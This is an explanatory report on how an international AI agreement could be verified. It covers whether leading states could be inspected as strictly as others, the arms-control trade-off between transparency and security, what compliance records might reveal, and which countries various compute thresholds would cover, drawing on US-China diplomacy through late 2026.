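# How AI verification could bind leading states as strictly as others

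## What it means to bind leading AI states equally

AI verification means checking whether the parties to an international agreement on artificial intelligence comply with it. It takes its vocabulary and many of its methods from arms control, where governments have counted missiles and sealed stores of uranium for decades. The leading powers have no agreement that limits the development of advanced AI, so nearly all the work on AI verification so far has been to design what such an agreement might forbid and work out what evidence of compliance a suspicious rival would believe.

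One worry about an AI agreement is that it would bind weak states but exempt strong ones. There is precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which requires states without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of their nuclear material but does not require this of the five states it recognizes as nuclear powers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, by contrast, American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's bases. An agreement on AI could follow either pattern. The question is what it would take to check the United States, China and any other leading AI power as strictly as everyone else. The hardest case is the leader, meaning the state whose developers are furthest ahead at a given time.

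### Chips, training and what outsiders can see

An advanced AI model is a file of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. During training, software feeds the model text or other data, measures how far the model's prediction is from what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across trillions of tokens (words or fragments of words) on thousands of specialized chips running together for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference. Training is expensive, but copying the weights costs almost nothing, so anyone who obtains them has the model without paying to train it.

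Compute means both these chips and the calculation done on them. Engineers measure the calculation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token, so training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference takes about two FLOP per weight per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Thirty billion such answers use as much compute as the whole training run, and a service with a billion users produces that many in a month if each user asks one question a day. A rule that covers only training therefore leaves out much of the computation done on the chips.

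AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. A person can carry data and algorithms out of a building on a drive, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and seal, and large numbers of them sit in data centers whose power lines and cooling plant are hard to hide. Harack, Trager and colleagues base their analysis in *Verification for International AI Governance* on this difference. They argue that states can place checkable controls on a physical asset more easily than on data or algorithms, and that AI chips outperform other hardware by so much that serious developers will keep needing them. Two of their own assumptions weaken the argument. They suppose that developers will learn to spread training over many distant sites with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms may quickly get more capability out of the same compute. If either proves true, monitoring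 only the largest data centers will not be enough.

In any one check, the prover is the state showing that it complies, and the verifier is the state or body checking it. In a reciprocal regime, every state plays both roles. Unilateral verification, such as satellite photography of construction sites and intelligence collection, needs no help from the state being checked. It gives a fair picture of how much a rival is building but a poor one of what the chips inside are computing. Harack and colleagues therefore put most of their hopes in cooperative verification, where the prover actively supplies evidence. Cooperation raises the fear that this evidence will expose secrets.

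Harack and colleagues also rate how well states could verify different kinds of agreement. For rules on computations in data centers, their rating is "no" today and "yes" after five years of serious effort. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it is "very limited" today and only "limited" after the same five years. These ratings are specialists' judgments based on known technology and deliberately pessimistic assumptions, and no pair of rival states has tried a full verification scheme.

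### Five meanings of "equal"

A government that demands equal treatment under such a regime may want any of five things, and a treaty can provide some of them without the others.

In the plainest sense, states are bound equally when a treaty's text gives every party the same obligations and exemptions. The text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty fails this test. Passing it means little on its own, however, because a ban on very large training runs has the same wording for a state with a hundred thousand advanced chips and a state with none, but only the first has to change anything.

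Equality can also mean the same number and depth of checks. Depth matters as much as number because a single visit could involve counting server racks from a doorway or spending a week taking chips out of their casings and reading records of their use.

Parties also have to pay for monitoring equipment and escorts, and their chips may stand idle while inspectors work. The same stoppage costs more in a hall full of new chips with customers waiting than in a half-used one.

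A fourth meaning is that each state gives away about the same amount of secret information unrelated to compliance, such as the layout of a chip cluster or a trick for training models more cheaply. Two states can grant the same access and lose very different amounts, depending on what that access reveals.

Finally, binding two states equally means that, after all the checks, each government should be about as confident in its rival's compliance as the rival is in that government's compliance. This depends partly on what each knew beforehand. A state whose AI companies publish accounts and argue with journalists has already made a good deal public, so identical inspections may leave its more secretive rival better informed.

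Identical treaty terms can give two states different chances of being caught. Suppose State A has 40 large data centers and State B has 10, and their treaty lets each make ten surprise visits a year to sites of its choosing in the other's territory, never the same site twice. Suppose also that each state hides one forbidden training run at one site, and that a visit to that site always finds it. State A's inspectors see all ten of B's sites and are certain to catch the violation. State B's inspectors see ten of A's 40 sites and, if they choose at random, have a 25 percent chance of catching it. If the treaty instead required visits to every site, inspectors would catch both violations, but A would host four times as many visits as B, at roughly four times the expense, and would expose many more rooms to foreign inspectors. As long as the states have different numbers of sites, the treaty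 cannot equalize both the number of visits and the chance of detection.

Equal confidence is closest to the ordinary meaning of strictness, because a rule binds a state about as tightly as its violations are likely to be detected. That reading favors the amended treaty and places the heavier inspection burden on whichever state has more to inspect, which will often be the leader. Whether a leader would agree to this is a separate question.

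### States that buy chips and states that design them

The problem is not limited to the United States and China. A handful of countries design or manufacture the most advanced AI chips, and most others import them. Suppose a regime relies on exporters to record each chip they sell abroad, ask where it will go and require the buyer to report on its use. This regime can bind an importing country closely but barely constrain the country that designs the chips. Companies there install the same chips without importing them, so the regime may have no record of those chips, even though it has one for every chip in the importing country.

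American export policy already resembles this, although it is one country's law rather than an agreement. The United States limits which chips China may buy. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American designer Nvidia, remained the best that China could buy under license. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten access further, including access to chips in data centers abroad where Chinese entities rent computing power, so the policy also affects firms in third countries. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build up its own chips. If that continues, a regime that relied on American sales records would cover less of China's computing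 power each year, while still fully covering countries that kept buying American chips.

Chinese scholars differ on the role other states should play. The newsletter aisafetychina collected their views in May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted reciprocity in areas such as incident reporting and model testing methods, and said that China would not accept compliance frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". Even perfectly symmetrical rules would not settle that complaint, because it concerns who writes them. Cai also held that AI governance must include the Global South and must not become a closed club of a few technological powers. By contrast, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a long-established foreign policy think tank in Beijing, held that only China and the United States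 have the capacity and convening power to bring the rest of the world to an effective framework. The two positions can be reconciled if these two states start and others join later, but the others would then be signing rules that the two largest powers had designed to suit themselves.

### Where diplomacy stands

Governments have so far agreed on very little that anyone could verify. American and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing written before the autumn 2026 talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel ended after the change of administration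 in Washington. The briefing attributes this to its staffing by generalist diplomats and White House officials, and says both sides still lack a body that clearly combines expertise with authority. CAISI, the American government's main center for testing advanced models, has the expertise but cannot license or block a model, and Beijing has no clearly empowered evaluator. Verification would face the same problem, since a verifier needs a counterpart with both the knowledge to answer questions and the authority to grant access.

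President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 restarted the process with an agreement to set up a new dialogue. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September; chip export controls were not part of the talks. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

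Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. Each government then published its own account, the American one in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and the Chinese one in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight Chinese items. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two passages on AI together, and they nearly match. Both establish a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and has the next exchange occurring "by" November 2026, while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in" November.

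Neither passage limits training, the use of models or chips, and neither provides for inspection or requires a government to show the other anything. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, pointed out that the fact sheet doesn't define "incident", and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of notice each side would give. Such a channel can still be useful in a crisis. Analysts in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the summit's steps were important because working groups can keep disputes from escalating. But each government chooses what to report through the channel, so a state could conceal an accident by not reporting it.

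These documents already use the language of equality. The Chinese text refers to "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and the title of the White House document includes "Fair and Reciprocal". Neither government has said which kind of equality it would want in checks on AI, and Washington's stated position leaves little room for such checks. Stan quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, as saying after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

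It is unclear whether the November exchange took place as a separate session. Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release. When the presidents met on 19 November, Xi urged closer coordination against AI's security risks so that the technology always stays under human control, according to the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). That account does not mention a round of the dialogue. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described the exchange as set for November. Abiri argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel is used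 only after something has gone wrong.

The one substantive claim from Shenzhen came from Bessent, who told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military action without human involvement. Xi's words in the Chinese account are more general and do not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Compliance would also be hard to check, since military use of AI is close to the area where Harack and colleagues consider verification least promising. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

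## Why proof of compliance can expose secrets

Most armed rivals, like Washington and Beijing on AI, have no obligation to show each other anything, even though two states that agreed to limit their weapons would both save money. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) find this incomplete, because a state can remove its rival's fear by letting inspectors in, and inspectors cost very little compared with an arms race. They argue that the obstacle is that inspectors with enough access to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. They call this the transparency–security trade-off.

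### How much access a deal needs and how much it can bear

The model has two states in a dispute, a prover that could arm in secret and a verifier that wants to prevent this. In each round, the verifier either takes a costly step, such as war or an arms build-up, or offers the prover a share of what they are disputing. The prover decides whether to admit inspectors, whether to accept the offer, and whether to pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail. The verifier has some chance of detecting an attempt, and a better chance with inspectors present, but it never gets a false alarm.

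In a deal, the prover gives up arming and the verifier makes more generous offers in return. If the verifier catches the prover cheating, it stops making those offers. Such a deal lasts only if it meets two conditions.

The first is that cheating must not pay. Let p be the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds in a given round, k its cost, and G what success would gain the prover compared with being caught. Let S be the most the verifier can offer as a reward for compliance, and T the transparency, meaning the chance that the verifier detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving aside the discount on future payoffs, the prover complies if

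[p + (1 − p) × T] × S ≥ p × G − k

The right-hand side is the average profit from cheating. The left-hand side is the average loss, since the prover forfeits the reward when its new weapons appear, or earlier if the verifier catches it. The required transparency is the lowest T that satisfies the condition.

The second condition is that the verifier must not prefer to exploit what it has learned. Let W(T) be what the verifier could get by breaking the deal and using its knowledge in a war or an arms race. Let X be what the prover could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming, and V everything the two have to share in future. The deal lasts only if

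W(T) + X ≤ V

If the two alternatives add up to more than V, no division of V can keep both states in the deal. W rises with T, because a verifier that sees more can do more damage. The tolerable transparency is the highest T at which the two alternatives add up to no more than V.

If a verifier's own spies and satellites already provide the required transparency, the states need no inspectors and the second condition does not matter. Otherwise, a deal is possible only if the required transparency is no greater than the states can tolerate.

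Suppose, for illustration, that a prover loses 1 unit by attempting to arm, has a 10 percent chance of success and gains 74 units if it succeeds, while the reward for compliance is 10 units. Cheating then brings an average of 0.1 × 74 − 1 = 6.4 units. To offset that gain, the verifier must detect 60 percent of the attempts that have not yet succeeded, since (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6) × 10 = 6.4. This requires transparency of 60 on a scale of 100. If the prover can tolerate only 40, there is no deal, although both states would be better off with one. If inspectors could raise the tolerable level to 70 by using equipment that shows whether the prover is complying and filters out most other information, any level between 60 and 70 would support a deal.

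The parties can also lower the required level by choosing a different limit. If a violation would gain the prover 54 units instead of 74, the verifier needs only about 38, and the original tolerance of 40 is enough. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state allowed a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a state allowed none, because one hidden bomb would matter less. Likewise, an AI agreement needs very close monitoring if one secret training run could decide the competition, and less if it would give a lead of a few months.

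Without the trade-off, the parties in this model could raise T as far as they needed, so a deal would always exist, however strong the temptation to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that both arm and both inspect, and find that no deal exists if the trade-off is too severe for either state. A reciprocal AI regime therefore has to be safe for its most exposed member.

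The second condition may be harder to meet for AI than it was for missiles, because an inspector could steal a model's weights but not a missile. A single leak could raise W(T) sharply.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three settings that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. The Iraqi case shows that a state guarding other secrets can look just like a state that is cheating. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The presidential palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and the office that had concealed the weapons programs also ran his bodyguard. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. American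 officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships by treaty without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open where spies could watch. Talks on armies and air forces failed. Factories could switch quickly from civil to military aircraft, so limits would have required inspectors like those the Allies had imposed on defeated Germany. Britain refused such inspections. Its Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and that Britain's safety depended on other countries not knowing this.

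During the Cold War, the level of inspection that both sides could tolerate rose. In talks on intermediate-range missiles from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials realized they could not accept the proposal either. Coe and Vaynman recount that it would have let Soviet inspectors demand entry to the factory that made Froot Loops breakfast cereal. For the second round of talks, American engineers designed an X-ray scanner for the gate of one Soviet missile plant, which made a permitted missile with the same first stage as a banned one. The scanner measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed, without anyone opening the canister. The treaty followed in 1987.

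These cases fit the model, but the main evidence of how severe the trade-off was comes from officials' own statements, and officials who dislike a treaty for other reasons can cite secrecy as an excuse. In the Soviet turnaround, for example, political leaders in Moscow concluded that the generals were mostly hiding disorder and waste, and overruled them. The tolerable level of inspection rose partly because different people were judging it.

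### Where data centers fall

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), a later study by one of the same authors, uses two variables to explain which technologies make the trade-off severe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It determines how much monitoring a treaty needs, so it mainly affects the required transparency. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. It determines how much else an inspector would see, so it mainly affects the tolerable transparency.

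Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapons technologies by how easily military uses can be distinguished from civilian ones and by how widely the technology is used. Some technologies changed category over time. Long-range missiles after about 1970 were easy to distinguish and had few uses, and the superpowers limited them. Warships and combat aircraft were easy to distinguish but widely used, so treaties relied on intelligence or restricted inspectors to certain places. Nuclear technology was hard to distinguish but had few uses, which helps to explain why so many states accept intrusive inspections of it. Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are both hard to distinguish and widely used, which include drones, cyber weapons, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and, since 1970, space technology. Almost no agreements emerged there, and the one exception, the Biological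 Weapons Convention, had serious verification problems.

The two studies disagree about why a proposed missile freeze failed in 1964 but a similar effort, the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, succeeded in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe put more weight on a change in the military missiles, which by the early 1970s sat in silos and no longer looked like space launchers. If satellites explain the success, better sensors may make an AI agreement possible, but if the missiles do, sensors will help less unless permitted and forbidden computing also come to look different.

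Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone, but they mean military AI systems whose purpose could be determined only from the code. Their data set leaves out components such as microprocessors, so it does not test controls on compute. A large AI data center is easy to recognize from outside, but the same chips can carry out a permitted training run or a forbidden one, and an operator can switch between them by loading different software. Integration is high because one cluster may serve paying customers, a developer's research and an intelligence agency. The largest clusters are expensive, which limits their number and makes verification somewhat easier.

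How much a verifier needs to see inside a data center depends on what the treaty limits. The verifier can learn much from outside, as with warships, if the treaty limits the number of large sites or their power supply. But if it limits what the chips compute, the verifier has to distinguish between activities that look alike in a place full of other secrets.

### What compliance records could reveal

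In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare in advance every training run above a compute threshold. To check those declarations, each country might ask the other for the following records.

| Record | What it helps to check | What else an analyst might infer |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Whether the state has more chips than it declared | How quickly it could put more computing behind a military or commercial project |
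| Links between chips | Whether the chips could work on one large run | How the developer designs its clusters and where the bottlenecks are |
| Log of chip use and outages | Whether a run stayed under the threshold | How often the developer starts experiments and how reliable the equipment is |
| Network traffic | Whether several sites are sharing one run | Which sites work together and which support national security work |
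| Training code and data | Whether the declared run is the real one | The methods that make the developer's models better or cheaper |

Even a list of sites has military value, since an adversary could use it to plan attacks or sabotage. Daley also warns that information that looks harmless on its own can reveal secrets when combined. For example, an analyst who compares a series of compliance reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers might work out when a developer plans to finish its next model. The verifier can also store the reports and analyze them years later with better software.

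A prover could share only its least revealing records, but these are weaker evidence of compliance. A power meter outside the building shows how much electricity the chips draw but reveals nothing about the model. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), a meter cannot by itself confirm that the declared computation took place. The operator controls the chips' clock speeds, number formats and idle states, which affect how much calculation a given amount of electricity can support.

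### Three inspections or seven

In the model, incentives determine how much transparency is required. In practice, governments argue over it, both internally and with each other. The best-known example comes from the negotiations for a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

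The United States had once insisted on 12 to 20 inspections a year. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) put the American figure at eight to ten and hoped that Khrushchev, who was offering two or three, would make a matching move. Khrushchev believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had already accepted between two and four, but Dean maintained that he had said eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a State Department history, notes that no interpreter was present. It also records Khrushchev's view that more than three inspections would amount to spying. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable precautions against espionage on the way to a site, but admitted that he did not fully understand the Soviet difficulty.

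The two sides met ten times in January 1963 before the Soviet side ended the talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. Washington lowered its demand to seven inspections a year. In April, a press report in Papers Past's *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* described an Anglo-American compromise of about 30 inspections over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. In July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. The treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal.

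Daley observes that the three and the seven each reflected a government's judgment about how much doubt it could accept, which no seismograph could have determined. Daley takes this point from the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, whose history of nuclear verification treats "adequate" verification as a political choice. Technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable answers, and politicians choose within it. For example, a state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Opponents of the ban assumed that this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and hide the work, and both sides had technical arguments. A compute threshold would raise similar disputes about how large a secret run the verifier must be able to detect, how quickly, and with what probability.

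Coe and Vaynman dispute accounts that blame domestic politics. They argue that without the trade-off, governments could simply adopt the level of monitoring that the most skeptical faction wanted. Their argument holds for factions that some level of monitoring would satisfy, but not for opponents who want no treaty and raise their demands each time someone meets them.

### Whether better monitoring helps

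Daley argues that these problems make one another worse. When a state that fears spying restricts the records it will hand over, its rival becomes less sure that the state is complying. The rival's officials and legislators cite this doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires deeper access and makes the first state more afraid of spying. AI speeds this up, because software that finds forbidden training runs in monitoring data can also find secrets there. Improved monitoring could therefore make agreement harder.

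Better inspection software can make a deal easier or harder to reach, depending on whether it speeds up finding violations more than it speeds up extracting secrets. Suppose a verifier needs 60 days of inspection a year and the prover tolerates 40. New software finds violations one and a half times as fast, so the verifier needs only 40 days. If the software extracts no additional secrets per day, a deal becomes possible. If it extracts secrets four times as fast, the prover may tolerate only 10 days, and the gap grows from 20 days to 30. Daley shows that the second outcome is possible but offers no measurements showing that it is likely.

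The Cold War record only partly supports the loop. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, better seismology had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted by March 1963. Washington cut its demand from as many as 20 visits to seven over the course of the negotiations, so doubt at home did not steadily raise the standard. Soviet tolerance for inspections did collapse, but the State Department's history does not connect this with better American instruments. The missile talks of the 1980s show two ways out of the loop. A scanner let the verifier get its answer without exposing the permitted missile, and reciprocity led the Americans to ask for less once they pictured Soviet inspectors in their own factories. Leading states that were exempt from an AI regime would not have that reason to ask for less.

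Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The scanner came close to this, but it measured an object with fixed dimensions, while developers keep changing how they train models. Cryptographers have a strict version called zero knowledge, which *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) defines as checking a claim about hidden data while learning nothing beyond what the claim itself reveals. Other designs allow a small, measured leak. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes an AI auditor that answers a limited number of questions about private material inside protected hardware, and calculates a maximum leak of about 80 bits per session. A hundred sessions could leak about 8,000 bits, or roughly a thousand characters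 of text, so a regime would have to limit the total leak as well as the leak per session.

Daley calls it a conjecture that states can filter what a hostile state learns through the agreed channels, and expects such filtering to slow the loop without fully breaking it. A filter on those channels cannot stop an intelligence service from drawing inferences from other sources. Daley also assumes that both states want warning of each other's progress, but a leading state that expected a lasting monopoly on advanced AI would not.

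Governments could test much of this before signing anything. One team could try to reconstruct a developer's training schedule from public sources alone, while another used the same sources plus filtered compliance reports. The filter would be working if the second team did hardly better, even after months of reports, but Daley's fear would be justified if its guesses kept improving. To test the political part of the loop, officials could write down in advance how large a secret run the system must detect and how often it may fail. If they demanded more after the system had passed, and no one had found a new way to cheat, the obstacle would be political and a better filter would not remove it.

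Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for joint testing. The group developed and tested monitoring methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work took two decades, but Daley wants the AI equivalent to run in short cycles that the parties can revise, because a verifier that discovers a forbidden run after someone has copied the finished model is too late.

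## Which states a single compute threshold would cover

Before states can check a limit on training runs, they have to agree on how large a run must be for the limit to apply. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a training run, model or data center falls under a rule. Countries train models of such different sizes that the threshold determines which of them the rule affects. Among the models researchers had identified from public information by mid-2025, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered only American developers, while 10²⁵ FLOP would also have covered developers in China, France and Saudi Arabia.

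### From parameters to chips

By the rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per token, the compute C for a training run is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and with 17 trillion tokens it would pass 10²⁵.

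Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and N then counts only the active ones. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token. Its developers trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent below a threshold of 10²⁵. If a treaty counted all the parameters, the same run would come to 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The lower figure also leaves out post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Post-training of 3 × 10²³ FLOP would be enough to take the model over the threshold.

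A verifier can also estimate a run's compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the length of the run. An advanced chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at best, but it spends part of its time waiting for data, so 40 percent use is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (7.8 million seconds), so a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32,000 chips. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean project that had 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for about 75 days. The developers expected 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second from each chip, which gave them a budget of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the two methods give very different totals for one run, something in the developer's declaration is wrong.

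### The lines in law and in a draft treaty

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both use 10²⁶ FLOP and place their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. None of these laws forbids a training run because of its size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that regulators rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them.

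Some treaty proposals set much lower limits and attach much heavier consequences to them. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty to halt progress toward superhuman AI. MIRI, an American group, expects such AI to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets three limits on training.

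| Line (FLOP) | Where it applies | What happens above it | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California, New York | Safety framework and incident reports, mainly for large firms | 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | European Union | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports | 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, all training | Prohibition | 320 |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft, further training of existing models | Prohibition | 32 |
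| 10²² | MIRI draft, all training | Approval in advance and monitoring | 3 |

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses. They chose 10²⁴ because it was slightly below the compute behind models near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴, and left a margin for better algorithms. They set a separate limit of 10²³ because anyone can download the weights of many older, larger models. A treaty cannot stop people from using those models, but it might stop them from training the models much further.

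The draft would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (an Nvidia chip whose speed serves as a common unit) to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, more than almost any hobbyist would spend. The drafters calculate that an unmonitored cluster of that size would take 7.3 days to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10²⁴, assuming low-precision calculation and 50 percent use. To stop owners from splitting up a cluster on paper, the draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work on the same job.

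In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight other treaty proposals and found that their strict limits varied a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Whose models and chips are above the lines

The research institute Epoch AI keeps the most detailed public list of large models. It names 33 that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. American developers made 26 of them, Chinese developers four, French developers two and a Saudi developer one. Only two, the American models Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10²⁶ FLOP. The list ends around mid-2025, and many of its figures are rough. Where developers published too little, Epoch AI inferred compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It thought another 22 models were probably below 10²⁵ FLOP but could not rule them out.

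The number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP has probably grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI gave a central projection of about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with a range from 10 to 80. Some of the new ones may be Chinese. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro (scaling01, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026). Training compute can't be determined from a total parameter count alone, so Kimi K3 could be above or below the European threshold.

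A threshold of 10²⁴ would cover more models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 above that level in mid-2025, including China's DeepSeek-R1 and the American gpt-oss-120B. South Korea has since added another, A.X K1.

Chips are almost as concentrated as large models. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States, about 10 percent is in China, including chips that China made itself, and about 18 percent is elsewhere. An older Epoch AI measure, based on known clusters in May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15 percent. The two methods differ too much to show whether China's share has fallen.

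China's figure is also the less certain of the two because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

These shares also depend on whether a treaty assigns a data center to the country where it is located or to its owner's country. At the end of 2025, five American companies owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute, some of it outside the United States. Inspectors would go to the host government about those foreign sites if the treaty went by location, but the US government would be answerable for them if it went by ownership.

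### Two opposite complaints

A leading state can object that a threshold applies to everyone in theory but only to its own companies in practice. The mid-2025 list supports this objection for a threshold of 10²⁶, since every known model at that level was American. At 10²⁵, 26 of the 33 models were American. The objection is wrong for a threshold of 10²⁴, which developers in several countries had already passed.

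Even at 10²⁶, the imbalance may not last. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy less than 2 percent of them. The country therefore has enough hardware, though its developers would have to gather those chips in one place and take them away from paying customers. Training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer whose runs are a tenth the size of the leader's will cross any fixed line about 17 months after the leader does. If the rule only requires reports, the leader would be the only one filing them for a year or two.

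Followers have the opposite complaint, that a treaty forbidding runs above a certain size would stop them from catching up with a leader that has already carried out its large runs. Whether they are right depends on how high the cap is. Grok 4 took about 50 times as much compute as the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A cap at 10²⁶ would stop xAI from repeating that run but let DeepSeek make its next one ten times larger, so a follower would gain ground. A cap at 10²⁴ would stop both companies from training another model as large as their current ones, but they would keep those models, and the American ones are better. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four. A low cap could preserve the American lead for as long as the treaty lasts.

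A cap on training also would not change the difference in chips. With about seven times as much compute as China, the United States could run its existing models for more users and for longer on each problem. However, Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their draft treaty, because the United States would give up the further progress its extra chips would make possible. Negotiators would compare the treaty with what they expect without it, which is a growing lead for the United States and a chance to catch up for China.

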